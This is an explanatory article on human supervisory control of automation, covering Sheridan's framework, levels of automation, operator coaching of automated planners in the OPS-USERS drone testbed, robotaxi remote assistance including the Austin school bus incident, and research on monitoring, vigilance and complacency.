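# Human supervisory control of automation: how operators monitor automated planners, set their priorities and coach them

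## What supervisory control is

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for automation, monitors it and corrects it, while the automation directly controls a machine or process. Engineers call this person the operator, to distinguish the role from those of the designer who built the system and the customer who pays for it. Operators work in power plants, chemical plants and airliner cockpits, and some supervise several unmanned vehicles at once. In many of these settings, the automation now includes software that plans what each vehicle or machine should do next. Much of the operator's job is then to judge the plans and change the software's goals.

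In a nuclear power plant, for example, automatic controllers keep temperatures, pressures and water levels close to target values, called set points, and correct small deviations without anyone's approval. The operator reads the displays, occasionally changes a set point, and decides when to start the plant up or shut it down. If something goes badly wrong, the safety system acts first, for instance by inserting boron rods or injecting coolant at high pressure, and the operator must take the steps that follow. The operator handles less threatening faults from beginning to end, according to *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a report from a workshop of specialists (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984).

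### Sheridan's definition and the five functions

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced the idea with his colleague Ferrell in 1967, in work on remotely controlled robots. The name comes from a comparison with an office supervisor, who gives general directions to staff. The staff turn these directions into detailed actions and summarize the results for the supervisor. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff.

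Sheridan and Hennessy give a strict definition and a broad one. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop. A computer closes a loop when it measures the process, compares the measurement with the target, acts on the difference and measures again. In the broad sense, the computer need only turn raw data into a summarized display, or one command into many detailed actions, even if it never checks the outcome. The two can look identical to the operator, but only a computer that checks its own results can cope with a disturbance while the operator attends to something else.

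Sheridan divided the operator's work into five functions: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Planning means deciding what the automation should do and when it should stop, and happens mainly during start-ups and shutdowns. Teaching (called "instructing" in the workshop report) means entering that plan in a form the computer can execute. For most of normal running, the operator monitors, checking whether things are satisfactory and adjusting set points while automatic control continues. Intervening means interrupting automatic control to end one task and begin another, take over by hand in an emergency, or carry out repairs. Learning means using all this experience to plan better next time.

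The functions form loops that run at different speeds. The fastest is within monitoring, where the operator sees a reading drift, changes a set point and looks again. A slower loop leads from intervening back to teaching, since an operator who has stopped a task usually has to tell the computer what to do instead. The slowest leads from learning back to planning. Sheridan and Hennessy place routine operation in the fast loop, minor faults in the middle one and major faults in the slow one, so after a major fault the operator must work out again what the plant should be doing.

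The list of functions is not fixed. Sheridan (1984) named six in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, because he counted discovering that the automation has failed or finished its task as a separate function. There is a good case for separating it, since noticing a fault and dealing with it are different skills, and people who watch reliable automation are often poor at noticing faults.

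### Two computers

Sheridan placed two kinds of computer between the operator and the process. The human-interactive computer accepts commands in terms a person would use, displays the state of the process and may offer advice. The task-interactive computer runs the process by reading sensors and driving valves or motors. One human-interactive computer can serve many task-interactive ones, so one person can supervise a whole plant or a group of aircraft. Sheridan suggested thinking of the task-interactive computers as robots that someone watches closely and reprograms often.

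The operator is often physically far from the machine. An underwater vehicle, for example, may be controlled over a slow communication link, and an operator steering it by hand would always be reacting to old images. If a task-interactive computer on board makes the fast corrections, only goals and summaries have to cross the link.

Sheridan also divided the human-interactive computer into a part that passes on commands and coordinates the machines below it, and a part that answers questions and gives advice. He compared them to an organisation's command staff and research staff. The simplest cases of supervisory control need almost none of this structure. Sheridan and Hennessy give the example of a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reverses the closing door.

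Layers of this sort hide detail from the operator. In normal running this is efficient, because the operator does not need to know what each low-level controller is doing. During a fault, it can make it very hard to tell what state the system is in. Sheridan and Hennessy also warn that if the human-interactive computer uses a capability the operator does not know about, and the display gives no explanation, the operator will take the result for an error.

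### Neighbouring kinds of control

In manual control, the operator continuously watches the system and corrects it, as a driver does when steering a car. A supervisor works intermittently and relies more on thought than on hand-eye coordination. Full automation is at the opposite extreme from manual control, with nobody setting goals while the system runs. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* that full automation is achievable where designers can predict the environment accurately and accept the consequences of failure, as with a conveyor belt, and that some human control remains necessary elsewhere.

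Shared control is easily confused with supervisory control. In a car with haptic shared control, the driver and an automatic controller both apply force to the steering wheel, so each changes the resistance the other meets. Sheridan and his student William Verplank distinguished sharing control, in which "both human and computer are active at the same time", from trading control, in which they take turns. A supervisor mostly trades control. Abbink and colleagues also count sharing a decision or a plan as shared control, which blurs the distinction somewhat. However, they exclude mission-planning systems that only support a person's decisions because, they argue, such systems do not complete the cycle from perception to action by themselves.

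Two other uses of the term can mislead a reader who searches for it. Industrial engineers use "supervisory control" to mean the software layer that coordinates many separate controllers across a plant or a pipeline. Supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded in the 1980s, is a branch of mathematics that involves no human operator. Its "plant" is a model that changes state when discrete events occur, such as a machine starting or breaking down. Its "supervisor" is an algorithm that disables certain events so that the plant never produces a forbidden sequence. The supervisor cannot disable some events, such as breakdowns, and much of the theory deals with what it can still achieve despite them.

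### Levels and stages of automation

Between manual control and full automation there is a wide range. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, tried to mark it out for remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous machines for such work did not exist, so they asked how much a computer could usefully take over short of that. Later authors usually reproduce their scale in a condensed form:

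| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
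| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, and ignores the person |

The boundary between "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" falls between levels 5 and 6. With a person in the loop, the automation does nothing until the operator approves. A person on the loop oversees automation that can act without approval of each step, so at level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator objects. When the operator is busy, work that needs approval waits in a queue, whereas on-the-loop automation carries on even if it is wrong. People often stretch "on the loop" to cover level 7 and above, where the operator can only correct an action after the fact, and by level 9 the oversight depends on what the computer happens to report.

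Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added a second dimension by separating four kinds of work that a machine can do: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each can have its own level of automation. A plant might automate almost all of its data gathering and analysis and still leave every decision to the operator. They wanted to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far, and they warned that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it.

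A lecture on NASA's engineering academy site shows how stages and levels of automation combine in a device that helps pilots avoid collisions. In the assessment stage, the device displays all nearby traffic if the level of automation is low, and only the aircraft most likely to be a threat if it is high. In the decision stage, a device with low automation offers a choice, such as climbing or turning left, while one with high automation commands a climb and sometimes executes it.

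### The dispute over levels

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, argued that levels of automation misdescribe work that people and machines do together. Part of their complaint is about how later authors changed and used the scale. The 1978 table ran to three pages, with one column for the person's functions, another for the computer's and arrows between them, and its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". The condensed list drops the person's column, and researchers applied it to whole jobs and teams.

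They also deny that the levels rank machines from least to most autonomous. A machine that only lists options for a person to choose from may still hold most of the power if it filters the list and the person has no other way of learning what the options are. A machine's autonomy also depends on how the task is defined, and almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough. The driverless cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race organised by the Pentagon's research agency, were fully autonomous at following a course but could not fetch groceries.

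Johnson and colleagues want designers to study interdependence, meaning what each party needs from the other. They call their method coactive design. Suppose a designer lets a computer go straight from listing options to selecting one, without waiting for a request from the person. On the scale, this is simply a higher level. An analysis of interdependence shows that the person can no longer direct the choice or see the alternatives. It also identifies help that is useful but not essential, such as a warning that a job is running late.

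In his textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explains that the levels of automation were a reply to the popular notion that a system either is automated or is not, and that the original paper was not meant to guide design. Wickens (2017) goes further in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, combining stages and levels into a single "degree of automation" and defending it as a model of a trade-off that designers face.

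The evidence for that trade-off comes mainly from a pooled analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) summarise in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. With more automation, routine performance was better and workload was lower, but performance was worse once the automation failed, and operators understood less of what was going on. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

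Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), object that only four of those experiments used anyone but students. Routine performance rose with automation in one of the four, fell in another and did not change in the other two. They also cite several airlines that abandoned their rigid definitions of levels because pilots combine autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that fit no single ranking. In their own simulator study, licensed nuclear operators were more aware of the situation with more automation. Wickens and colleagues reply that in this study a plant valve failed while the support software kept working, so the study did not test what happens when automation fails. They accept that it is an open question whether the effect extends to complex real work.

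Neither side's data settle the objection that Johnson and colleagues raised. An experiment can show that more automation helps in routine conditions and hurts when things go wrong, but a designer still wouldn't know from that result who depends on whom for what. The critics seem to be right about this, and Sheridan more or less concedes it in his disclaimer. The scale still works well for the narrower purpose of stating who makes the final choice in a single decision, and when. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, treats the level of automation as one of several design choices, and one that can change during the work. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, would use levels to sketch a new system and coactive design to work out its details.

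### Planners, objective functions and brittleness

An automated planner is software that assigns tasks to vehicles, machines or agents and puts them in order. If three drones have to carry medicines to nine clinics, there are just under 20 million ways to divide the clinics among the drones and order the stops, far too many for a person to compare. The planner takes over much of what Sheridan called planning and leaves the operator to focus on setting the goals. It can work at any of the levels above. At level 4 the planner proposes one plan, at level 5 it dispatches the drones once the operator agrees, and at level 6 it dispatches them unless the operator objects in time.

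To compare plans, the software needs an objective function, a formula that gives each candidate plan a score. The designers of the drone system might count the minutes of flight, T, and the minutes spent over housing, H, where a crash would do the most harm:

score = T + λH

The planner looks for the plan with the lowest score. The weight λ (lambda) sets how many extra minutes of flying are worth accepting to avoid one minute over housing. Suppose the direct route to a clinic takes 40 minutes, 3 of them over housing, and a detour takes 50 minutes with none. If λ is 2, the direct route scores 46 and beats the detour's 50. If λ is 5, the direct route scores 55 and the detour wins. The two routes tie at λ = 10/3. Only λ differs between the two cases, and it is a person's judgement about risk, entered as a number. Designers usually also add constraints, which are rules that no plan may break,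 such as a limit on battery use.

Now suppose that λ is 5, that the detour crosses a park, and that today the park is full of people at a concert. The designers' map shows housing but not crowds, so the detour still scores 50 and the planner still chooses it. This is brittleness, a planner's tendency to fail when its designers did not build in something that matters. Unlike a breakdown, it sets off no alarm, because the planner has found the best route by its own formula.

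Sheridan and Hennessy had the same difficulty in mind when they reported the belief, held in 1984, that human supervisors were far better than computers at optimising in nonroutine circumstances. They thought this was partly because nobody could put all the criteria into numbers. They offered no measurements, and computers have improved enormously since, but a faster search still can't account for a criterion that the formula leaves out.

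An operator who has heard about the concert could lower λ to 2, which would bring back the direct route and keep this drone away from the park. But that would also send the other drones over housing wherever it saved them enough time, and any drone whose best route still crossed the park would keep crossing it. Closing the park to all drones for the day is better because it protects the crowd without changing the original judgement about housing.

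## The operator as decision support for the automation

In the concert example, the operator has information that the planner lacks, and supplies it by closing the park. The planner still works out every route. The operator is supporting the planner's decisions, whereas "decision support" usually means software that helps a person decide.

### Two directions of support

Decision support usually means that a program helps a person decide. A dispatcher who has to send aircraft around a storm, for example, might ask a program for alternatives, get three routes with their fuel costs, and pick one. Much of the design work for supervisors aims to improve this kind of help. For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 specialists in unmanned systems to work out what displays and tools one person would need to oversee several vehicles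 and missions. They started from the supervisor's limits, because vehicles will become far more capable while people's attention and memory stay the same. But they also expected the supervisor to compensate for the automation's limitations, so in their scheme the person also gives the automation some support.

The roles can also be reversed, so that the software makes most of the decisions and the operator supplies judgement it lacks. The main reason to do this is that automated planners are brittle. Mary Cummings, an engineer then at MIT, and her colleague Bruni argued that in uncertain, changing conditions it is rarely clear what the best plan would be, and that the meaning of "best" can change during a mission. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) summarises their argument, which adds that a planner may rely on a wrong assumption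 or settle on a plan that is better than every similar plan but not the best overall. An operator might correct the assumption or direct the planner to search for a quite different kind of plan.

### Generator, moderator and decider

Bruni and Cummings described how people and software share a decision by dividing it into three roles. The generator develops workable solutions and begins to evaluate them. The moderator keeps the process moving, for instance by prompting someone to choose. The decider makes the final selection and can veto a solution. A person, a program or both can fill each role. Clare explains that each role gets a score from −2 (automation alone) to 2 (person alone), with 0 for an even balance.

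The dispatcher's program would score about (2, −1, 2) for moderator, generator and decider, because the dispatcher starts the process and makes the choice while the program produces most of the options. The Patriot missile-defence system scores (−2, −2, 1). It detects a target, works out a response and fires unless the operator objects within about 15 seconds. On the ten-level scale this is level 6, which reflects the veto but not the operator's lack of any part in working out the response. The veto can also give the operator less control than its score implies. Patriot batteries have killed three NATO airmen whom the operators could not identify as friendly in the time they had.

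When the person supports the automation instead of the reverse, what changes is mainly the person's part in generating options. The dispatcher looks at options the program has already produced, whereas an operator who closes a park changes which options the planner can produce. That operator may also make the final decision. In the MIT test system described next, a person approves every new schedule. In driverless taxis, at least as the companies describe them, the software makes the final decision.

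### How OPS-USERS works

Many of the experiments on coaching use OPS-USERS, a test system that researchers at MIT and the company Aurora Flight Sciences built with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes a version in which one operator with a single screen supervises four simulated vehicles: a helicopter, a fixed-wing aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. An unknown number of targets move around the map, and each may be friendly, hostile or unknown. The team has to find as many targets as it can, track the hostile and unknown ones, and destroy the hostile ones.

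Searching comes first. The software divides the map into cells and gives each a probability of containing an undiscovered target. When a vehicle's sensor covers a fraction f of a cell, the software updates the probability p:

new p = old p × (1 − f)

If a cell has a probability of 0.20 and a vehicle sees three-quarters of it, the probability drops to 0.05. Between visits, some probability spreads back in from neighbouring cells, because targets move. It spreads faster if the mission planners expect fast targets.

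Each vehicle then chooses the path most likely to reveal something new, but it looks only four waypoints ahead. The software replans every second, and with five choices at each waypoint it would have to compare 625 paths at four waypoints and 390,625 at eight. Because it plans over such a short range, a vehicle can search its surroundings well but miss a promising area on the far side of the map. The operator sees the whole map, with the uncertain areas greyed out, and can right-click on a neglected spot to add a search task with a priority and a time window.

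Once a vehicle finds a target, the operator labels it hostile, unknown or friendly and gives it a priority. Vehicles usually leave the target and come back later, since following it continuously would tie them up. The software calculates when they should return based on how quickly the area where the target could be is growing, which depends on the target's last known speed. If the vehicles stay away too long, the software counts the target as lost and they have to search for it again.

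When the operator labels a target hostile, the software also creates an attack task, which only the armed aircraft can perform. This aircraft shadows the target and cannot fire until the operator confirms the label and approves the launch. In the experiments, the operator worked under orders from a simulated command centre, which sent permission to fire through a chat window. The last kind of task is refuelling, which the software handles alone to keep the operator's workload down.

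Planning happens in two places. On the ground, a program called the central mission manager works out which tasks the team could fit into a schedule. If it finds a schedule predicted to perform at least 10% better than the current one, a button on the operator's screen flashes green. The button opens a comparison tool that shows the current schedule, the proposed one and a working copy the operator can change, each as a shape. The more colour in a shape, the more ground the vehicles would search and the more tasks they would complete at each priority.

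The operator can drag an omitted task into the working copy, and the software tries to rebuild the schedule around it. If there is not enough time or fuel, or if more important tasks need the vehicles, the software takes the task back out. The operator then accepts one of the new schedules or keeps the current one, and the software sends nothing to the vehicles until the operator has approved it.

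The operator approves a list of tasks. The vehicles allocate these tasks among themselves and may later swap them without the operator's approval. Cummings and colleagues describe this operator as "on the loop", which fits the way the vehicles allocate tasks. But for new schedules and weapon release, the operator is in the loop, because the software waits for approval.

### A round of bidding

The vehicles share out the tasks by auction, using the consensus-based bundle algorithm. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced it as one of two decentralised methods for fleets of autonomous vehicles. Each vehicle builds a bundle of candidate tasks and bids on each one. The bid is the amount the task would add to the score of that vehicle's plan. Vehicles then exchange bids with their neighbours, the highest bidder keeps each task,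 and the outbid vehicles revise their bundles. The two phases alternate until nothing changes.

This example shows how the auction handles an operator's request. Suppose a helicopter and a plane patrol a straight coast, both flying one kilometre a minute. The helicopter is at kilometre 0 and the plane at kilometre 10. Each vehicle's bid for a task is the task's value minus the minutes the vehicle needs to reach it. For simplicity, tasks take no time to perform. At first the only task is to revisit a target at kilometre 6, worth 20. The plane is 4 minutes away and bids 16. The helicopter is 6 minutes away and bids 14, so the plane gets the task.

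Now the operator suspects that something is hiding near kilometre 16 and adds a search task there, worth 40. Both vehicles put the search in their bundles first, because it would add most to their scores, and then consider the revisit:

| Vehicle | Bid for the search | Bid for the revisit |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | 40 − 6 = 34 | 42 − 34 = 8 |
| Helicopter | 40 − 16 = 24 | 20 − 6 = 14 |

The plane's bid for the revisit has fallen from 16 to 8. If it flew to kilometre 6 first, it would score 16 there, but it would not reach the search area until minute 14 and would score only 26 for the search. The total of 42 is 8 more than the 34 it could score from the search alone. Searching first and then revisiting would score even less. The helicopter would pass kilometre 6 on its way to the search area, so the revisit would not delay it.

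When the aircraft compare bids, the plane wins the search by 34 to 24 and the helicopter wins the revisit by 14 to 8. The helicopter drops the search and recalculates its remaining bid, which is still 14, and the auction ends. The combined score is 48, the highest of the four possible ways to divide the tasks. By adding one search task, the operator changed what both aircraft do without giving the helicopter an order.

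The vehicles exchange bids without sending the calculations behind them, which keeps the auction fast. In OPS-USERS, planning ten tasks for four vehicles took less than a second. If the communication network is connected, the vehicles always reach an assignment in which no two claim the same task. They can continue their plans if the link to the ground fails, and losing one vehicle does not stop the others from planning.

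But an auction can miss the best division of tasks. Suppose each vehicle has time for one task, and the plane bids 10 for task A and 9 for task B, while the helicopter bids 9 for A and 2 for B. The plane gets A and the helicopter gets B, for a total of 12. Swapping the tasks would raise the total to 18. Unlike brittleness, this error would be fixed by a better search, without help from a person.

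### Who decides what, and why

The designers divided the decisions roughly by the kind of thinking each one needs:

| Decision | Who makes it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which vehicle does which task, and by what route | The vehicles | Fast calculation, even without a link to the ground |
| When to revisit a target or refuel | The vehicles | The answer follows from measured quantities |
| Where to search nearby | The vehicles | They can compare many short paths every second |
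| Which distant area deserves a search | The operator, if the vehicles neglect it | Experience of where targets might hide |
| Which tasks belong in the schedule | The software proposes and the operator approves | Priorities change during the mission |
| Whether a target is hostile | The operator | A mistake could be very serious |
| Whether to fire | The operator | The consequences are grave |

This way of thinking goes back to a 1951 report by Paul Fitts and his colleagues, which compared the abilities of people and machines. Clare reproduces an example of a Fitts list, in which machines are better at speed and consistency, and people are better at recognising patterns and reasoning from incomplete information. Some of these comparisons are now badly out of date. In 2011, Cummings and colleagues favoured leaving identification to the operator because of the severity of mistakes and the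 lack of progress in automatic target recognition. Image recognition has improved enormously since then, so their argument now depends more on the severity of mistakes.

Lists of this kind also encourage designers to give each task entirely to one side. Price, whose work Clare describes, added a region where people and machines perform about equally well, and Sheridan objected that allocating functions need not mean handing over whole tasks. In OPS-USERS, for example, the vehicles can search without the operator, but in one experiment operators who worked with the planner found up to 50% more targets than the planner found when a person simply accepted its plans.

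On the three-role scale, OPS-USERS would score around (0, −1, 2). The software prompts the operator when it has a better schedule, but the operator can open the comparison tool at any time. The software generates most of each schedule, and the operator makes the final choice. As is usual, the software supports the operator's decisions, in this case with coloured shapes, but the operator also supports the software's decisions through search tasks and labels entered on the same screen.

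When the operator gives the software bad information, the consequences depend on the kind of information. A search task in an empty area wastes some flying time. If a task would need too much fuel, the software removes it from the schedule, because it can check fuel itself. Labelling a friendly target as hostile is far more dangerous, because the software will send the armed aircraft to shadow the target and cannot detect the mistake itself. The only protection is a confirmation step before firing, which is performed by the same operator who mislabelled the target.

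### Robotaxi remote assistance

When a driverless taxi's software meets a situation it cannot interpret, it can send a question to a person in an office and use the reply in deciding what to do. The industry calls this remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a post on the company's website, describes how its remote staff work. They answer specific requests from the driving system, which can use or reject their advice. They do not continuously monitor any car or group of cars.

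Waymo gave a fuller account in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, reported in Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The company said that advice reaches the car within seconds on average and that the car resolves most of its questions on its own. The onboard system remains the "primary, real-time authority". In one exception to this advisory role, some US-based staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour to get out of a traffic lane, but Waymo said they had done so only in training.

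If this account is right, the arrangement would score about (−2, −1, −2), which is close to the extreme of using a person as decision support for a machine. The car decides when to ask, does most of the work of finding a solution, and makes the final choice. The person contributes some judgement but has no veto.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, disputes this description. He accepts that Waymo's staff do not steer the cars remotely, but he argues that someone who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, and he cites a reported Waymo mishap that involved this. Waymo had told a Senate committee that remote information is just one additional input to the car. Koopman replies that the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also just one input to a computer, and nobody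 doubts that the person pressing it is driving.

The pedal comparison shows that calling something an input doesn't settle how much influence it has. But pressing a pedal nearly always has the intended effect, so the comparison would be misleading if Waymo's cars often overrode their advisers. The dispute therefore depends partly on how often the cars reject advice and whether they are right to do so.

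Koopman also suggests that a Waymo car may drop from Level 4 to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it seeks help. In the car industry's classification, a Level 4 car handles all the driving within set limits and needs nobody to take over, while a Level 2 car needs a human driver to supervise throughout. This part of his case seems weaker, because a remote assistant who answers one question may not be supervising the car at all. If the assistant is doing a driver's job, it is only a small part of it, done without the driver's continuous view of the road. More practically, Koopman argues that people should judge the safety of the car and the remote assistant together, whatever they call the assistant.

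### The school bus in Austin

A case from Austin, Texas, tests the idea that the car can reject bad advice. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on an undivided road to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus displaying these signals, and an empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop.

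The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered no. The car set off again and passed the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, three of them before the car sent its question, and nobody crashed.

The car correctly stopped at first, but drove on after a person gave it a wrong answer. This is the reverse of the usual argument for adding a person to an automated system, which is that the person will notice what the software misses. The car might also have driven on without the help. Austin's school district had reported several other incidents since the start of the school year in which Waymo cars passed stopped buses, and in December 2025 Waymo had issued a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles.

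NTSB's preliminary account gives no probable cause. It does not explain why the agent answered no, or establish whether the car failed to recognise the stop arms or recognised them but gave more weight to the agent's answer. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven companies said that their driving systems would ignore dangerous advice, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, concluded that the Austin incident cast doubt on this. The companies also refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. Outsiders would need that figure, among others, to work out how often cars follow advice and how often the advice is wrong.

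Waymo was the only company with remote assistants abroad, and the only one at which a substantial share of them had no US driving licence. About half work overseas, and Waymo requires them to hold a local licence. Among the companies that gave figures, the average one-way delay between car and assistant ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Besides giving advice, Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour.

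Markey's office asked whether a missing US licence or a slow connection might explain the Austin mistake. Neither looks very likely. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's typical delay within the United States is about 150 milliseconds, which should matter little for a question about a stationary bus. The same delay matters much more to someone steering remotely. The report cites research suggesting that remote driving can become dangerous at 300 milliseconds, but found no research that sets a limit for remote assistance.

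### Advice that the car cannot check

Some advice is easy for a car to check. If an agent suggests a path around a parked lorry and a cyclist moves into that path, the car can detect the cyclist and refuse to go. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", which is a reasonable promise for suggested paths.

An answer to a question of fact is harder to check, since the car usually asks because its own evidence is inconclusive. Some invented numbers make the difficulty clearer. Suppose the car puts a 50% probability on the bus having active signals, and agents give the wrong answer to such questions 2% of the time. After the agent says no, the probability that the signals are active is

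(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.02

so the car is now 98% sure that it may go. It has used the advice sensibly, and it will still be wrong in one such case out of 50. If its own sensors had made it 99% sure that the signals were active, the same answer would have reduced that to about 67%, and it would have had good reason to stay where it was. The freedom to reject advice is only as useful as the car's other evidence.

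The car should also consider how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that passing a bus while children are boarding is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily. Then the car should move only if the probability of active signals is below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. After one agent answers "no", the probability is still 2%, which is 20 times too high, so the car should keep waiting even though the agent is probably right. A car designed this way can avoid acting on wrong advice without detecting that it is wrong, as long as it has a realistic estimate of how often such advice is wrong and a rule that requires more certainty before a dangerous move than before a safe one.

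If a car acts on whatever answer it receives, the agent's answer is formally advice but works like a command. Koopman is right about such cases, even if the paths the same agent suggests really are advice that the car can test. The car's position resembles that of the Patriot operators, with the roles of human and machine exchanged, because the operators had the power to overrule the machine but not enough information to know when they should.

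With the same invented numbers, a "no" from a second agent would lower the probability of active signals to about 0.04%, low enough for the car to move. This holds only if the two agents make their mistakes independently. If both look at the same unclear image or misunderstand the question in the same way, the second answer may add very little. To be useful, the second agent would need a different camera view or more time to look.

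## Monitoring automation that rarely fails

The robotaxi in Austin sent a question when its software was uncertain. An operator who monitors automation often gets no such prompt and has to notice problems without one. Sampling is choosing which display to look at and when, detecting is noticing that a reading is not what it should be, and diagnosing is finding out why. An operator with four drones might check the second drone's fuel gauge every few minutes, see that the fuel is lower than the plan allows, and work out that the drone has been flying into a headwind.

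Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Monitoring is an activity that helps to produce this knowledge. A good briefing may also give an operator plenty of situation awareness before they look at any gauges, while someone who checks every gauge on time may still not realise that their drone will run out of fuel on the way home.

### How often to look

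John Senders, who studied attention in pilots and other operators, worked out how often a person needs to look at a changing display. He used the theorem that a wave can be reconstructed from separate readings only if there are at least two in each cycle. If the fastest change in a signal has a frequency of W cycles per second, the operator must look at it 2W times a second.

Suppose the fastest fluctuation in a tank's level repeats every 20 seconds. Then W is 0.05 Hz, and the operator must look 0.1 times a second, or once every 10 seconds. If each look takes one second, five such displays take half the operator's time. Ten would take all of it, leaving no time to diagnose anything.

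Displays can also need attention at the same time. In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) proposed analysing this with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, because people can attend to only one source at a time. If each of the five displays needs attention a tenth of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it simultaneously about 8% of the time. At least one must wait, even though the operator is free for half the session.

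Senders tested his rule on five undergraduates, who watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. They looked at each dial 0.05 + 2.44W times per second, fairly close to the prediction, according to *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018). But in later experiments with six dials, the rate for five high-school students rose much more slowly with W, following 0.18 + 0.61W. They looked at the fastest dial about half as often as the rule requires, and at the slowest about three times as often. One possible reason is that people forget where a slow pointer was and go back to check.

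Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker, and got results close to the original. They could also see what each pointer was doing when someone looked at it, which 1960s equipment could not record. People looked at irregular intervals, and their chance of looking at a dial depended on where its pointer was and how fast it was moving. They also came closer to the rule when the fastest dials were in the middle of the display, where looking took less effort. The rule therefore seems more useful for estimating how much attention a set of displays needs than for predicting where someone will look next.

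It also assumes that anything worth noticing will show up as movement in a signal. A drone's route over the concert crowd looks like any other on the screen, so the operator can't use a signal's frequency to decide how often to check for one.

### What a look is worth

Senders's rule gives the rate at which an operator must look at a signal to follow it completely, whether or not the signal is worth following. In 1970, Sheridan added that the operator should weigh what a look can reveal against its drawbacks, mainly the time it takes away from other things.

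A simplified example shows what follows from this. Suppose faults begin at a rate of r per second, each second of an undetected fault costs c, and each look costs k. An operator who looks every T seconds will, on average, find a fault T/2 seconds after it begins. The average cost per second is

k/T + rcT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2k/rc). If a fault occurs once every 10,000 seconds, c is 1 and k is 2, the best interval is 200 seconds. If the designers then make faults four times rarer, it doubles to 400 seconds. A sensible operator therefore looks less often at more reliable automation, and finds its rare faults later.

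Jaime Carbonell applied similar reasoning to a whole panel of instruments. In his model, looking at one instrument delays looking at the others. The risk of neglecting an instrument is the harm that would result if it exceeded a limit, multiplied by the chance that it will, which grows with the time since the last look. The operator should look next at the instrument with the highest risk. Carbonell and his colleagues tested this model experimentally. Eisma and colleagues note that it has received little attention since, and that nobody had tested Sheridan's model with eye-tracking equipment.

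### Vigilance and complacency

These models assume that people can keep looking as often as they should. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps, and to report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement, and later experiments have found it in many other watching tasks.

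A different explanation for missed faults is complacency, in which operators check too little because the automation has been working well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced the best-known evidence for it, using a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In four 30-minute sessions, volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The volunteers had to step in when the automation missed a malfunction.

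For half of the volunteers, the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the other half, it switched between these two rates every 10 minutes. Volunteers with constant automation detected about 33% of its failures, while those with changing automation detected 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

In a second experiment, watching the gauges was the only task. Detection was very efficient, and varying the automation's reliability made no difference. Fatigue from watching is therefore unlikely to be the main reason people monitored badly in the first experiment, when they also had to steer. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reports more generally that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and that it affects experts as well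 as novices.

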